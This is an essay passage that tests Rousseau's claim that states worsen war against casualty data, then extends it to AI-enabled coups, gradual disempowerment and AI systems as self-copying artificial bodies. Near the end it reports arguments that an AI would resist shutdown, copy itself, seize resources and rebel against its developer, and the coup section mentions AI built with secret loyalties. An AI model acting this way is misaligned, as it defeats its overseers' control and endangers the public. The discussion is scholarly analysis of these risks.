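If states are compared with persons living apart, Rousseau's claim that states make war worse is true almost by definition. Governments can also stay enemies without fighting. The armistice of 1953 stopped the fighting in Korea, but over the next seventy years the two sides signed no peace treaty and kept large armies near the ceasefire line. Rousseau would have called this a state of war. He warned that such a lull can be more dangerous than open war, because an enemy may be waiting for a good moment to attack.

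Rousseau also distrusted many peace treaties between states. He wrote that a victor makes war to force the loser to accept further harm in peacetime, such as tribute or the loss of land. He called this kind of peace a continued war, and a crueller one, because the loser no longer has the right to defend himself.

The claim is doubtful when states are compared with small societies. Feuds pass from one generation to the next, much as rivalries between states pass from one government to the next. A state also has a government that can make peace for everyone and punish those who break it. Clans often lack one, so any cousin can start the killing again. According to Science News' *Scientists battle over whether violence has declined over time*, the Israeli political scientist Azar Gat holds that much of the fall in violence in early states came from a drop in murders and blood feuds, which government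 and law helped bring about.

### How many people it kills

Rousseau's remark about the greater mass of states is true in the sense that a bigger state can lose more people in a single war. But the evidence suggests that its people are less likely to die in one than the people of a smaller state.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over the long run, partly because of states. By his figures, societies without states lost an average of about 524 people per 100,000 to war each year, while Germany lost about 144 per 100,000 a year over the twentieth century, including both world wars.

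The American anthropologists Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt answered Steven Pinker in 2017 with a study of annual war deaths in 11 chimpanzee communities, 24 human groups without states, and the countries that fought in the world wars, 19 in the first and 22 in the second. They found that larger human societies lost a smaller share of their people but a larger number. Scientific American's *Steven Pinker*, an article on the dispute, reports that the number rose faster than population growth alone would predict, but if the share fell, deaths must have risen more slowly than population. Falk concludes that small societies need not be more violent than large ones, only more exposed, like a person alone in a dark alley compared with one in a football crowd. But if a village can easily lose a tenth of its people to a raid, living there is dangerous however peaceful the villagers are.

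Pinker objected that population size explains little about who died. The Soviet Union lost nearly 1 per cent of its people a year in the Second World War and India almost none, which he attributes mainly to India's distance from the main fronts. His objection weakens any conclusion about population size drawn from comparing the countries in a world war. It doesn't help Rousseau, though, because it also weakens the conclusion that larger states suffer more.

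In *Population is the main driver of war group size and conflict casualties*, Oka, Kissel and colleagues (2017) estimated how a society's *war group*, the number of people it commits to fighting, grows with its population, and how deaths grow with the war group. They fitted a power law to each relationship, so that one quantity is proportional to the other raised to a fixed exponent. An exponent below 1 means that larger populations commit a smaller share of their people to fighting, or that larger war groups lose a smaller share of theirs. An exponent above 1 means that the share rises with size.

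| Relation | Cases | Exponent (95% interval) | Effect of a tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| War group, by population | 295 societies | 0.86 (0.78–0.93) | 7 times as many fighters |
| Deaths, by size of war group | 430 conflicts | 1.18 (1.12–1.25) | 15 times as many deaths |
| War dead, by population, in the two world wars | 65 national cases | 0.82 (0.61–1.03) | 7 times as many deaths |

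The second row surprised the researchers, who had expected large armies, with their many clerks and drivers, to lose a smaller share. It gives Rousseau some support, since bigger forces kill more people per fighter. The researchers think better weapons may play a part, but that civilian deaths when large societies break down are the more likely cause. In the Biafran war in Nigeria (1967–1970), they write, about 150,000 people fought and around a million died, of whom only 50,000 to 75,000 were combatants. Famine and the collapse of public health killed most of the rest.

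The effects in the first two rows nearly cancel out. If a country with ten times the people fields seven times the fighters, and deaths rise with the war group to the power 1.18, it loses about ten times as many people, or the same share of its population. This calculation only roughly combines two separate estimates, but it agrees with the third row, whose interval runs from a clear fall in the share of dead to no fall. For 47 smaller wars fought by the United States and Britain, Oka and colleagues found no relation between population and deaths, presumably because deaths depended on how many soldiers each government sent.

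Kissel and colleagues conclude that, after allowing for scale, small societies and states do not differ in how much they invest in war or how deadly it is. Their evidence covers only 18 small societies for the size of war groups and 21 conflicts for deaths, so they could easily have missed a real difference. They note that observers recorded the small societies during wars, while many of the modern states in the data were at peace. When they compared the small societies only with states that were at war or had conscription, the gap in investment shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Kissel also notes in *War, what is it good for?* that up to 40 per cent of the people in hunter-gatherer populations may be involved in fighting.

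Adjusting for scale also addresses a different question from Rousseau's. It can show that people in states are no gentler than people in villages, but a villager's risk of dying in war still depends on the actual size of his village. A fair comparison therefore keeps the number of people the same. At Pinker's rates, war kills about 5,200 people a year among a million living in a thousand villages. If the same million live in one state, it kills about 1,400 a year, even if that state's rate matches Germany's in the twentieth century. One war between states is much worse than one raid, but the villages fight far more often.

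Pinker's rates may be too high. Anthropologists often described small societies while they were at war, and Oka and colleagues warn against using archaeological remains of isolated conflicts to measure past violence in general. But the village rate would have to be less than a third of Pinker's figure for the two rates to be equal. The evidence therefore suggests fewer deaths per head in states than in small societies, though no one can say precisely how many fewer. It does not cover Rousseau's solitary persons.

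### Whether great wars are becoming rarer

Averages don't show how bad the worst cases are. A thousand villages are unlikely to all be destroyed in the same year, but a single war between large states can kill tens of millions of people. This would matter less if such wars were dying out, and they may be, since no two leading powers have fought a full-scale war against each other for decades.

The American computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2018) tested whether this long peace marks a change. He fitted a model to 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, assuming that the chance of a war and the spread of its possible sizes stayed the same throughout. The model reproduced the record well, including the violent decades from 1914 to 1945 and the quieter ones afterwards. He estimated that the quiet would have to last another 100 to 140 years before one could distinguish it from luck. Wars vary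 so much in size that a few decades cannot show whether anything has changed. He also estimated that, among wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, those ten times as deadly are only a little over three times as rare.

In *Only the Dead* (2019), the American political scientist Bear Braumoeller found that states started conflicts with one another less often after the Cold War, but he saw no downward trend in how deadly wars become once they have begun. Pinker's case is therefore stronger for the distant past than for the years since 1945.

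The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish project that counts deaths in organised violence, recorded 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most in data going back to 1946. Eleven of them killed at least a thousand people in battle that year. Organised violence as a whole killed about 160,000 people, or roughly 2 in every 100,000 people alive, so a high number of conflicts can coincide with a low death rate. All but a handful of the 61 conflicts took place within states, but Russia's war against Ukraine accounted for about 76,000 deaths, nearly half of the year's total.

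This supports only a narrower claim than Rousseau's. States have probably lowered the yearly risk of dying by violence compared with small societies, while making possible a single catastrophe that small societies could not have caused. Someone who cares more about the worst case than the average risk may therefore not prefer a world with states.

### Law at home and none abroad

Rousseau objects to the oppression people suffer under states as well as to the number of dead. The reordered manuscript opens with a man reading books of law and morals, which persuade him to admire the peace that governments have established. He closes the book and sees around him a starving crowd under a handful of oppressors, and the strong everywhere armed against the weak with the power of the law. The people bear it quietly, and Rousseau compares them to Ulysses's companions in the Cyclops's cave, waiting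 to be eaten. Then the man looks further off and sees burning towns and ten thousand dead on a battlefield.

Rousseau concludes that because individuals live under laws while peoples remain in the state of nature, we suffer the disadvantages of both conditions and find safety in neither. He writes that by doing too much or too little we have done nothing, and have put ourselves in the worst possible position. He makes much the same point in his essay on Saint-Pierre's plan, where people end private wars only to start national ones "a thousand times more terrible". He also thinks the law of nations is weaker than the law of nature, because people at least feel natural law in their hearts, whereas states keep the law of nations only while it suits them.

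Hobbes had already answered that kings who threaten each other still protect their subjects' industry. He would have said that the farmer behind the frontier has lost some freedom but can now harvest his crops. Rousseau's argument does not refute this, because suffering from two evils is not always worse than suffering from one. Suppose that life without any government would do a person 10 units of harm. A government removes this, but its taxes and bad laws do him 2 units of harm and its wars do him 3, so he suffers half as much harm as before. If life without government would have done him only 1 unit of harm, he now suffers five times as much. Rousseau and Hobbes disagree mainly about how harmful life without government would be, and neither had any means of measuring it.

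There is some evidence about small societies, and it favours Hobbes. Besides Gat's point about early states, Pinker reports that Europe's murder rate fell by a factor of ten to fifty from the Middle Ages to the twentieth century, while governments were taking over the punishment of crime. The protection that Hobbes expects from a king is real. But governments have also killed great numbers of their own subjects, and these deaths support Rousseau's argument even when they occur in peacetime.

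Rousseau's complaint also depends on how people are governed. He blames princes who recognise no limit on their power and who justify force against citizens as law and against foreigners as reason of state. Citizens then lose the will to resist, and foreigners lose the means. In a republic with just laws, citizens still face foreign armies but are no longer subject to arbitrary force at home.

Hobbes's answer is weakest once war reaches the farms. *Estimating indirect mortality impacts of armed conflict in civilian populations*, which used the Uppsala data for 193 countries from 1990 to 2017, reports that countries in conflict lost an average of 19 people per 100,000 a year in battle. Their civilian death rate was 1,273 per 100,000, against 962 in countries without conflict, a gap about sixteen times as large as the losses in battle. Part of the gap must come from poverty, which both shortens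 lives and makes conflict more likely. It still suggests that the ruin of hospitals, trade and farming may kill more people than weapons do.

These figures do not clearly support Rousseau, however. Most of the conflicts were fought within countries, where a government had lost control of part of its own territory. Hobbes feared this danger most, and he could fairly attribute these deaths to too little government.

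### Absorption and the death of a state

Absorption is a different kind of harm from the other three. Small societies, unlike individual people, can absorb one another, and absorption has largely ended the world of small societies. Yet it also removes the parties to a war by turning enemies into fellow subjects. If one state absorbed all the others, war between states would stop, along with the deaths and lasting hostility that Rousseau blamed on it. He therefore cannot count both permanent war and complete absorption as the final result. He can still say that the process kills people and that the survivors lose the right to govern themselves.

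How much a conquered people loses depends greatly on the conqueror. Rousseau mentions that the Romans thought the greatest mercy they could show a defeated people was to let it keep its own laws, while Sparta's conquerors made a point of abolishing the laws of Lycurgus, the city's legendary founder. A people that keeps its laws loses less than one that doesn't, although both of their states lose their independence.

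Rousseau's definition of war implies that, in one respect, war between states could be better than violence between persons. The enemy in a war is a state, which exists only by agreement, so the state could in principle end without anyone being hurt, whereas a private fight to the death could not end that way. Rousseau writes that if someone could cut the social pact at a single blow, the state would die at that instant "without a single man having to die".

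Rousseau explains why a war rarely destroys a state without killing people. The social pact exists in the general will, not in a document, so an enemy cannot easily destroy it directly. The enemy instead attacks what sustains it: the government, laws, customs, property and finally the people. Rousseau thought killing was only one means to this end. He recalls that when the Lydians revolted, Cyrus of Persia punished them only by making them live a soft and idle life. He also distinguishes people as citizens, who belong to the state, from the same people as men, who do not. An army that starves a province to punish its inhabitants attacks them as men, which the war gives it no right to do.

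States have ended without bloodshed, though usually by their own decision. Czechoslovakia divided into two countries on 1 January 1993 after its politicians negotiated the terms. Austria's end in March 1938 is closer to Rousseau's single blow. German troops marched in and met no armed resistance, and within two days a law declared the country part of Germany. But over the next seven years, Austria's new rulers murdered about 65,000 Austrian Jews.

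## States and firms whose growth depends less on people

In the last of his ten steps, Rousseau describes the state as a loosely joined body. Its citizens have lives of their own, and friction uses up much of their combined strength. He considered this a weakness, but it has also restrained rulers, because a king can use only as much force as his subjects will supply. Artificial intelligence could loosen that restraint by doing work that states have always needed people to do.

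Rousseau knew only states made up entirely of people, so applying his argument to AI is an inference from his text. AI bears most directly on his claim that a state can always grow. The limits that stopped earlier empires came largely from the difficulty of getting people to fight, pay taxes and follow orders far from the capital.

### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

In August 1991 a group of Soviet ministers and generals tried to take power in Moscow. They sent tanks into the city, but the commandos they expected to storm the Russian parliament refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Although the plotters included the heads of the army, the police and the KGB, they still needed their troops' consent.

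*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from this kind of dependence. Someone who wants to seize power illegally needs people to use force for him and then officials to run the country. Any of them may refuse, resign, leak the plan or change sides, so he has to win over many people and cannot go far beyond what they will tolerate. If AI systems could do this work and would obey whoever instructed them, he might need only a handful of helpers. The paper describes three ways this could happen. The head of a government or company could staff it with systems loyal to him alone, a developer could build secret loyalties into systems that others then rely on, or a small group could have sole use of systems far better than everyone else's at planning, weapons design or hacking.

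Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a similar argument about governments already in office. A government cannot badly mistreat its soldiers and police, or the part of the population it recruits them from, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Individual soldiers can also refuse orders. Automated forces would weaken both checks, and better surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it grows large enough to matter.

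This affects Rousseau's tenth step in two ways. He thought that states need lively passions to make up for their slow movements, but a ruler with obedient machines can fight without first stirring up his people's love of country, so there is less reason to expect passionate states. The ruler also loses a check on his ambition, because an army of machines could fight a long and pointless war without mutinying. Rousseau complained that kings seldom risk anything in war except their subjects' lives, but subjects have sometimes rebelled, as when the garrison of Petrograd mutinied in 1917 and the tsar fell.

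No government is close to having such an army. The drones that both sides use in Ukraine need operators, repair crews and factories, and the people who build and supply automated weapons can refuse as well. But there are fewer of them than soldiers, and most would have to refuse long before anyone gave the order they objected to. Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and that governments divide control of military systems among several people. Under these remedies, too, a refusal would depend on a design decision that a few people had made years earlier, whereas in Moscow it depended on the judgment of the men at the scene.

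### Workers and taxpayers

A ruler who no longer needed soldiers would still need money. Most governments get it by taxing what their people earn and spend, and Kulveit and colleagues think that much of the attention governments give citizens comes from this need. In their account, people keep a state working in their interest explicitly, as when they vote, and implicitly, because the state relies on their labour, taxes and military service. States that wanted skilled workers and willing recruits built schools and extended political rights. Even autocracies had to invest in education, which Kulveit and colleagues count among the reasons South Korea and Taiwan became democracies about two generations later.

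Suppose a government collects 100 units of tax, 80 of them from workers' wages and purchases. A long strike that cuts this revenue in half costs the government 40 units. If AI comes to do most of the work, and only 10 of the 100 units still come from workers, the same strike costs the government 5 units. It can then wait until the strikers give up, though they may be just as angry.

Kulveit and colleagues call the result gradual disempowerment, a loss of human influence over governments, economies and culture that can happen without any AI system seizing power. People might remain rich while having less and less say, or they might eventually struggle to meet basic needs because other uses of land and energy paid better.

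The nearest existing case is the *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends little on its citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for a tax on AI use, cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent much of their oil money on public jobs and subsidies. Kulveit and colleagues give better evidence, which concerns political influence. They point out that people who pay no tax take less part in politics, and that a government with money to hand out can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

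Norway suggests that oil income does not inevitably make a government less responsive to its people. It was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one while saving much of the income in a public fund. Dependence on taxpayers may help create responsive government without being necessary to keep it. But Norway still needs Norwegian nurses, teachers and police officers, because oil replaces only their taxes. AI could replace both their taxes and their work, so its effect may be stronger than oil's.

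*Position* proposes taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to care about citizens. The tax would also make governments depend on AI for revenue, which the paper warns against. It could help only if the law required the government to spend the money on its people and a later government could not easily repeal it.

The change would also affect what a state gains by expanding. Rousseau's state looks for new members because people, as taxpayers and recruits, have been the main source of a state's strength. If strength came mostly from power stations, chip factories and data centres, a crowded province would add little, while a thinly settled one with cheap energy might add a lot. Governments would have less reason to conquer people but no less reason to take land. Conquered people might also fare worse. Rousseau thought a victor would do better to enslave them than to kill them because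 he could use their labour, but a victor with machines would not need it.

Governments may adopt AI for the work of the state even if they would prefer to keep depending on their people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a country which relies on human soldiers, officials and workers could fall behind countries that hand more of this work to AI, and that fear of this will push all countries to adopt it. Some governments already describe AI as a competition between countries. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) takes its title from the period when industrial Europe pulled away from the rest of the world, and quotes President Trump's promise that America will win the AI race. A government that sees AI as a race measures its success by comparison with other states, as Rousseau said all states must.

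However, the pressure is weaker than it sounds. Conquest has ended very few states since 1945, even though many have neglected their armies. As long as that lasts, a country that kept human officials and soldiers would probably become poorer and less influential than its neighbours, but it would survive.

### Why large organisations lose control

Even when people are willing to obey, orders may not reach them intact. Economists have studied this limit mainly in firms. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Coase asked why firms exist when people could simply trade with one another. He answered that using a market has costs, since one has to find prices and negotiate contracts, and that a firm saves some of these costs by letting a manager direct people within agreed limits. This raised the question of why one big firm does not carry out all production.

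The American economist Frank Knight, as Coase quotes him, wrote that the chance of a monopoly offers "a powerful incentive to continuous and unlimited expansion", which some equally strong force must offset if competition is to survive. Knight's firm resembles Rousseau's state, except that it grows for profit. Coase found the offsetting force in the costs of management. As a firm grows, each further transaction becomes harder to organise and managers make more mistakes, especially if the work is varied or spread over many places. The firm stops growing when organising one more transaction would cost it as much as buying on the market or leaving the transaction to another firm.

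In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson described more exactly one such problem, which he called *control loss*. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) sets out his reasoning at length. The head of a large firm cannot speak to every worker, so orders go down through layers of managers and information comes back up through them. Each person who passes a message on changes it a little. Williamson cited the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had eighteen people redraw a picture of an owl, each copying the previous drawing. The last drawing was recognisably a cat. If 90 per cent of an instruction survives the first step and 95 per cent of that survives the second, 85.5 per cent reaches the worker.

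In a simplified version of Williamson's model, the loss of instructions between managers and workers can sharply limit a firm. Each manager directs ten people and earns twice as much as each of them. Each production worker earns 1 unit and would make goods worth 2 if instructions arrived intact. Managers' pay adds about 0.25 units per worker, bringing total pay to about 1.25, so the firm makes a profit only while more than 62.5 per cent of each instruction reaches the workers.

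| Share of an instruction that survives each step | Steps before the firm makes a loss | Largest profitable number of production workers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 100 |
| 90% | 4 | 10,000 |
| 95% | 9 | 1,000,000,000 |

No firm has a billion workers, and one that tried to hire that many would meet other limits first. But the table shows that a small improvement in communication, from 90 to 95 per cent, is enough to reduce control loss from what stops a firm growing to a minor expense.

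AI could make this kind of improvement. If the Qing emperors had had software to read and sort every letter, they would not have had to give up on hearing complaints about corrupt officials, and no official could have altered the information on the way. Such software could also send a leader's instructions directly to everyone and answer questions about them, so an organisation might need fewer layers of managers.

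The first of three objections comes from van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, who think control loss can never be cured. They simulated how communication between levels changes over time and concluded that every organisation, hierarchical or not, eventually becomes uncontrollable, meaning that its head no longer has the information needed to see what is wrong. Their conclusion assumes that every exchange garbles some information, and an AI system that summarises reports can garble it too. Ten managers who misread an order will probably misread it in different ways, and the head may notice the discrepancy. If one system passes the order to everybody, they may all receive the same mistake.

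Economists have also disputed Williamson's model. Calvo and Wellisz (1978) argue that whether layers limit a firm's size depends on how it supervises people, and that layers set no limit if employees cannot tell when their work is being checked. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this and cite a mathematical refutation. Constant automatic monitoring would come close to meeting Calvo and Wellisz's condition, but it addresses laziness better than misunderstanding, since a worker who receives the wrong instruction can still carry it out diligently.

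The third objection comes from Coase. He expected the telephone to make firms larger because it made distant work easier to direct. But he added in a footnote that an invention will make firms smaller if it lowers the cost of using the market more than it lowers the cost of managing. AI might make it so easy to find, hire and check outside suppliers that a firm of twenty people could do what once took two thousand. Similarly, easier trade makes small countries more viable, as Alesina and Spolaore argued.

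In Williamson's model, control loss never makes a larger firm produce less in total. If 90 per cent of an instruction survives each level of the hierarchy, ten times as many workers produce nine times as much. The firm stops growing because its wage bill rises tenfold. This agrees with Rousseau's remark that small states have more vigour for their size, but not with his claim that every state has a maximum strength. It also suggests that a state which conscripts its soldiers, and so pays them less than they could earn elsewhere, will keep growing past the point where a firm would stop. Cheap AI officials would let it grow further still.

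### Firms as artificial bodies

The British political theorist David Runciman thinks that people have lived with artificial agents for centuries. In *The Handover* (2023), he compares states and corporations with robots. Both are "made not born", a phrase from the book quoted in Engelsberg Ideas' *Leviathan 2.0* (2023), and can take decisions and keep commitments that outlast everyone who made them. The Irish Times (2023) notes in its review that the comparison is limited because a state consists of human beings and a robot does not. This difference matters most for Rousseau's argument, because the human beings are the source of the friction.

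A firm fits Rousseau's idea of an artificial body. The legal scholar Melissa Durkee writes in *States, Firms, and Their Legal Fictions* that nobody can point to a thing in the world and say that it is a firm. We can see a logo, a building and people at work, but the law determines which people speak for the firm. If the law dissolved it, the building and the people would still be there, as Rousseau said of the people and land of a state. Edward Thurlow, an eighteenth-century English lawyer and politician, complained that corporations have "neither bodies to be kicked, nor souls to be damned". A firm also has no natural size. Limited liability, which caps what owners can lose when a business fails, lets it raise money from people who know nothing about it.

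But a firm, unlike a state, has a ruler above it. Hobbes disliked large corporations for this reason, and called them lesser commonwealths in the bowels of a greater one, like worms in a man's entrails. Because firms are subject to a state, they have much less to fear from one another. A firm may lose its customers to a competitor ten times its size, but the competitor cannot legally seize its factories or shoot its staff. If the firm fails, its employees look for other work. Rousseau's premise that a stronger neighbour is a danger therefore holds only weakly among firms, and many small ones operate without trouble beside large ones.

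A court can also break up a firm. In 1911 the United States Supreme Court upheld an order that split Standard Oil into 34 companies, and in 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone networks to settle a case that the government had brought. Rousseau imagined ending a state, an artificial body, at a single blow without killing anyone. Governments fairly often do this to firms, and they can do it because they have authority over them.

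In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) the Supreme Court called the corporation "a creature of the State". Hessen disputes this in *Corporations*, arguing that by the mid-1840s incorporation in the United States was usually automatic and the state had no independent part in it. Even if he is right about how firms come into being, a government's power to break up a firm does not depend on having created it, since governments also punish people, whom they did not create.

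The law can restrain a firm only if the government is strong enough to enforce it. At the start of the nineteenth century, the East India Company governed much of India and had a larger army than Britain's. It operated thousands of miles from Parliament and behaved much like one of Rousseau's states, growing at its neighbours' expense. Parliament still ended the company's rule in 1858, after a rebellion in India had discredited it.

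A firm that led in AI could be hard to restrain because the government might rely on it. If a ministry's work ran on one company's systems, breaking up the company could stop that work. According to publicity for Runciman's book, states and corporations will increasingly battle over AI. The government would still control the police, the courts and the land on which the company's computers stood. It would keep that advantage as long as its officers did not also depend on the company's systems.

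### Outgrowing the rest without conquest

Rousseau thought that a state can become stronger only at its neighbours' expense. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how a country that led in AI might produce nearly all of the world's output without taking anything from anyone. It presents its conclusions as tentative and excludes military force from its analysis.

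In recent history, economic growth has been roughly *exponential*, with output rising by about the same percentage each year. If two countries grow at the same percentage, the ratio between their outputs stays the same. Growth could become *superexponential*, meaning that the percentage itself rises, if AI and robots could do all human work. A country could then spend its output on making more workers, who would produce more output, and so on. No country can do this now because it cannot manufacture human workers.

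Forethought illustrates this with an equation in which a country's growth rate is proportional to its output:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is the country's output at the start, *t* is the number of years since then, and *k* sets the pace of growth. If *k* is 0.001, a country that starts with an output of 60 will at first grow at 6 per cent a year, and one that starts with 40 will grow at 4 per cent.

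| Year | Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

In this example, the smaller country's share of total output has fallen from 40 to 2 per cent without any conquest, even though its own output has nearly tripled. This contradicts Rousseau's claim that a state can grow only at its neighbours' expense, since the smaller country has lost only its relative position. Yet it supports his claim that inequality between states can grow until one absorbs all the others. The small state would survive only because the large one chose not to absorb it.

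The equation cannot hold indefinitely, because it makes the larger country's output infinite shortly before the seventeenth year. Any real economy would run short of energy, materials or useful inventions first. The gap between the two countries at that point would depend on when the shortage came, and the table shows that most of the gap opens in the last two years.

Forethought considers several objections and narrows its claim in response. The first is that countries that trade grow as a group, so a country with a quarter of the world's output, as the United States has, would lose to a bloc of all the others. The leader would need more than half of world output to win alone. Forethought thinks this is possible because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. A share of 25 per cent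 cannot grow eightfold, but the figure makes sense if the ratio of American output to everyone else's does. That ratio would rise from 25 to 75 to 200 to 75, giving the United States about 73 per cent of world output.

Britain is an awkward precedent in other ways. It acquired the largest empire in history over roughly the same period, so its rise is hardly an example of growth without conquest. It also lost its lead because other countries copied its machines, and by 1913 the United States and Germany each produced more manufactured goods.

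The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that followers can copy technologies the leader has to discover, which is partly how Japan and China grew so fast in the twentieth century. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek built its R1 model with techniques developed in the United States. Forethought also expects most new factories to be outside the leading country, because most of the world's workers and machines already are. For example, American AI systems might teach workers in German factories to build robots, which would then be in Germany. To stop this, the leader's government would have to forbid its companies from making some of their most profitable sales. Forethought doubts that it would, unless a small group had seized power or a bloc of allies had united against rivals it feared.

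A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that secrets leak through people, so a foreign government would have nobody to bribe at a company that had replaced its staff with AI systems. The commenter thinks even a small nation with a lead of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow everyone else, unless the others attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. If so, the friction Rousseau saw in human organisations has also helped to keep states equal by spreading inventions between them.

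The commenter's proviso matters a great deal. At year 10 in the table the larger country has just over twice its neighbour's output, and at year 15 it has six times as much. A neighbour that understood the equation would see that it could resist now but soon could not. Rousseau thought many attacks were unjust precautions against this kind of threat. A country could therefore bring on a war by growing, even if it conquered no one and wanted nothing that belonged to others.

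### Electricity, chips and the pace of adoption

Superexponential growth requires building things very quickly. Forethought estimates that the leader could pull far ahead only if output eventually doubled every couple of years or faster, while in recent history countries have taken about thirty years to double theirs. It acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth very much.

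Electricity is one reason for doubt. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030. That is rapid growth for a power grid, but much slower than doubling every year. At that rate, data centres would take a little over six years from 2024 to reach the world's current electricity consumption. The agency also reported that a new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in rich countries, and an economy that doubled every two years would have to double two to four times in that period.

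Companies can avoid some of this delay by building power stations beside their data centres. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) lists Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. By the agency's figure, the world's data centres drew an average of about 47,000 megawatts in 2024, about fifty times the capacity of Colossus 2. Multiplying their computing a hundredfold would take about 5,000 sites of that size with equally efficient chips, and fewer with better ones.

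Memory chips show how hard it would be for a leader to do without other countries. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the special fast memory that AI processors need, and a new factory takes years to build. Forethought accepts that no country can make advanced chips by itself, and imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. It argues that a country growing fast enough could soon recover and might think dominance worth the loss. This argument assumes that the fast growth has already begun.

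Firms must also learn to use AI before it can affect output. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reported that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. Large companies have moved faster. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 40 per cent of firms with revenues above a billion dollars were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 per cent.

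The consultancy Capital Economics estimates that AI could add up to 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth in the decade after widespread adoption, and much less in the euro zone and China. Even if no other country gained anything, ten years of this would raise the American share of world output from 25 to about 28 per cent. That would be a considerable advantage, similar to those that have worried states in the past, but far less than the half of world output that Forethought's argument requires. The two forecasts differ mainly because Capital Economics expects AI to make human workers more productive, while Forethought asks what would happen if AI replaced them.

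A single firm would face these limits more severely. Forethought works out what it would take for one company to outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might hold for some months or years. In that time it would have to acquire more machines and factories than everyone else combined, and the world's stock is worth about $400 trillion. If the company started with $1 trillion of equipment that could build more of itself, and that equipment doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Forethought had estimated a doubling time of about a year once AI could do all human work, which would give the company about $1.7 trillion after the same nine months. It later judged the faster pace more plausible than it had at first, because AI systems might improve greatly before the building began. The government would presumably have noticed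 by then and could still send inspectors or soldiers to the factories.

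## AI systems that can be copied and enlarged

People are still in charge of the states and firms that use AI, but an AI system may itself be an artificial body, since people made it and it has no natural size. Rousseau never considered such a body, and some of the ten steps in his argument apply to it better than others.

### Which of Rousseau's premises an AI system meets

Rousseau's fifth step, that an artificial body has no fixed measure, applies more fully to an AI system than to any state. Training produces a file of numbers, the *weights*, which determine how the system responds. Anyone with the file and enough suitable computers can run one copy or ten thousand, and each running copy is an *instance*. A soldier or an official takes about twenty years to raise and educate, but a new instance is ready once the computer has loaded the file. The owner can also run the system on faster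 machines or let it work longer on each problem.

Growth still requires chips and electricity, which are scarce for AI systems as they are for states and firms, and later copies usually add less than earlier ones. If a tenth of a job consists of steps that must follow one another, a thousand copies finish it only about ten times as fast as one copy does. Rousseau's remark that large states have less vigour for their size therefore also applies to large groups of copies.

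Growth is harder to define for AI systems than for states. A state that annexes a province becomes one larger state, but an AI system that copies itself might become either one larger agent or two agents of the old size that compete with each other. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill discuss this in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). If an instance cares as much about resources that go to another instance as about its own, copying resembles annexation, but if it does not care about the other's resources at all, copying creates a neighbour. Having the same weights does not guarantee that instances care about each other's resources, because two identical agents can each want the same thing for themselves.

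The sixth and seventh steps, in which an artificial body has to compare itself with others and then has to outgrow them, fit less well. A chess program has no natural size, and it plays better on a bigger computer. Its strength is purely relative, because its rating comes from its results against other players. Yet an ordinary chess program does nothing to get a bigger computer, and it is not afraid of stronger programs. Rousseau's states outgrow their neighbours because they have rulers who look ahead and worry. An AI system would need goals that gave it a similar reason, and those depend on its training. (Here an AI system "wants" something if it reliably chooses whatever brings that thing about, whether or not it feels anything.)

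AI systems also do not live in a state of nature, because companies run them and governments rule the companies. A system therefore has little to fear from a stronger system, but it may have more to fear from its developer. Forethought imagines an AI system that develops an unintended goal of making paperclips. If it starts making them openly, the company will modify it or shut it down. For such a system, the people around it are the stronger neighbour, and it loses little by rebelling even if it will probably fail.

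### Why almost any goal might lead to growth

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a chess-playing robot that could take any action open to it in the world, not just make moves on the board. He argued that, without special precautions, it would resist being switched off, because it could then win no more games. It would also break into other machines to copy itself and acquire resources whatever the danger to others, because more computers would let it win more games.

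In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point as *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. His list of such means includes survival, preserving one's goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. In one of his examples, a system whose only goal is to calculate digits of π has a reason to acquire unlimited resources and to remove people who might get in its way.

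Rousseau's state could stop expanding if it had no neighbours, but an AI system built to calculate π could not, because there is always another digit. Bostrom therefore gives a reason for expansion that doesn't depend on rivals, whereas Rousseau, writing about states, mostly explained it by fear. Bostrom's system also has reason to fear others, since they may be able to switch it off.

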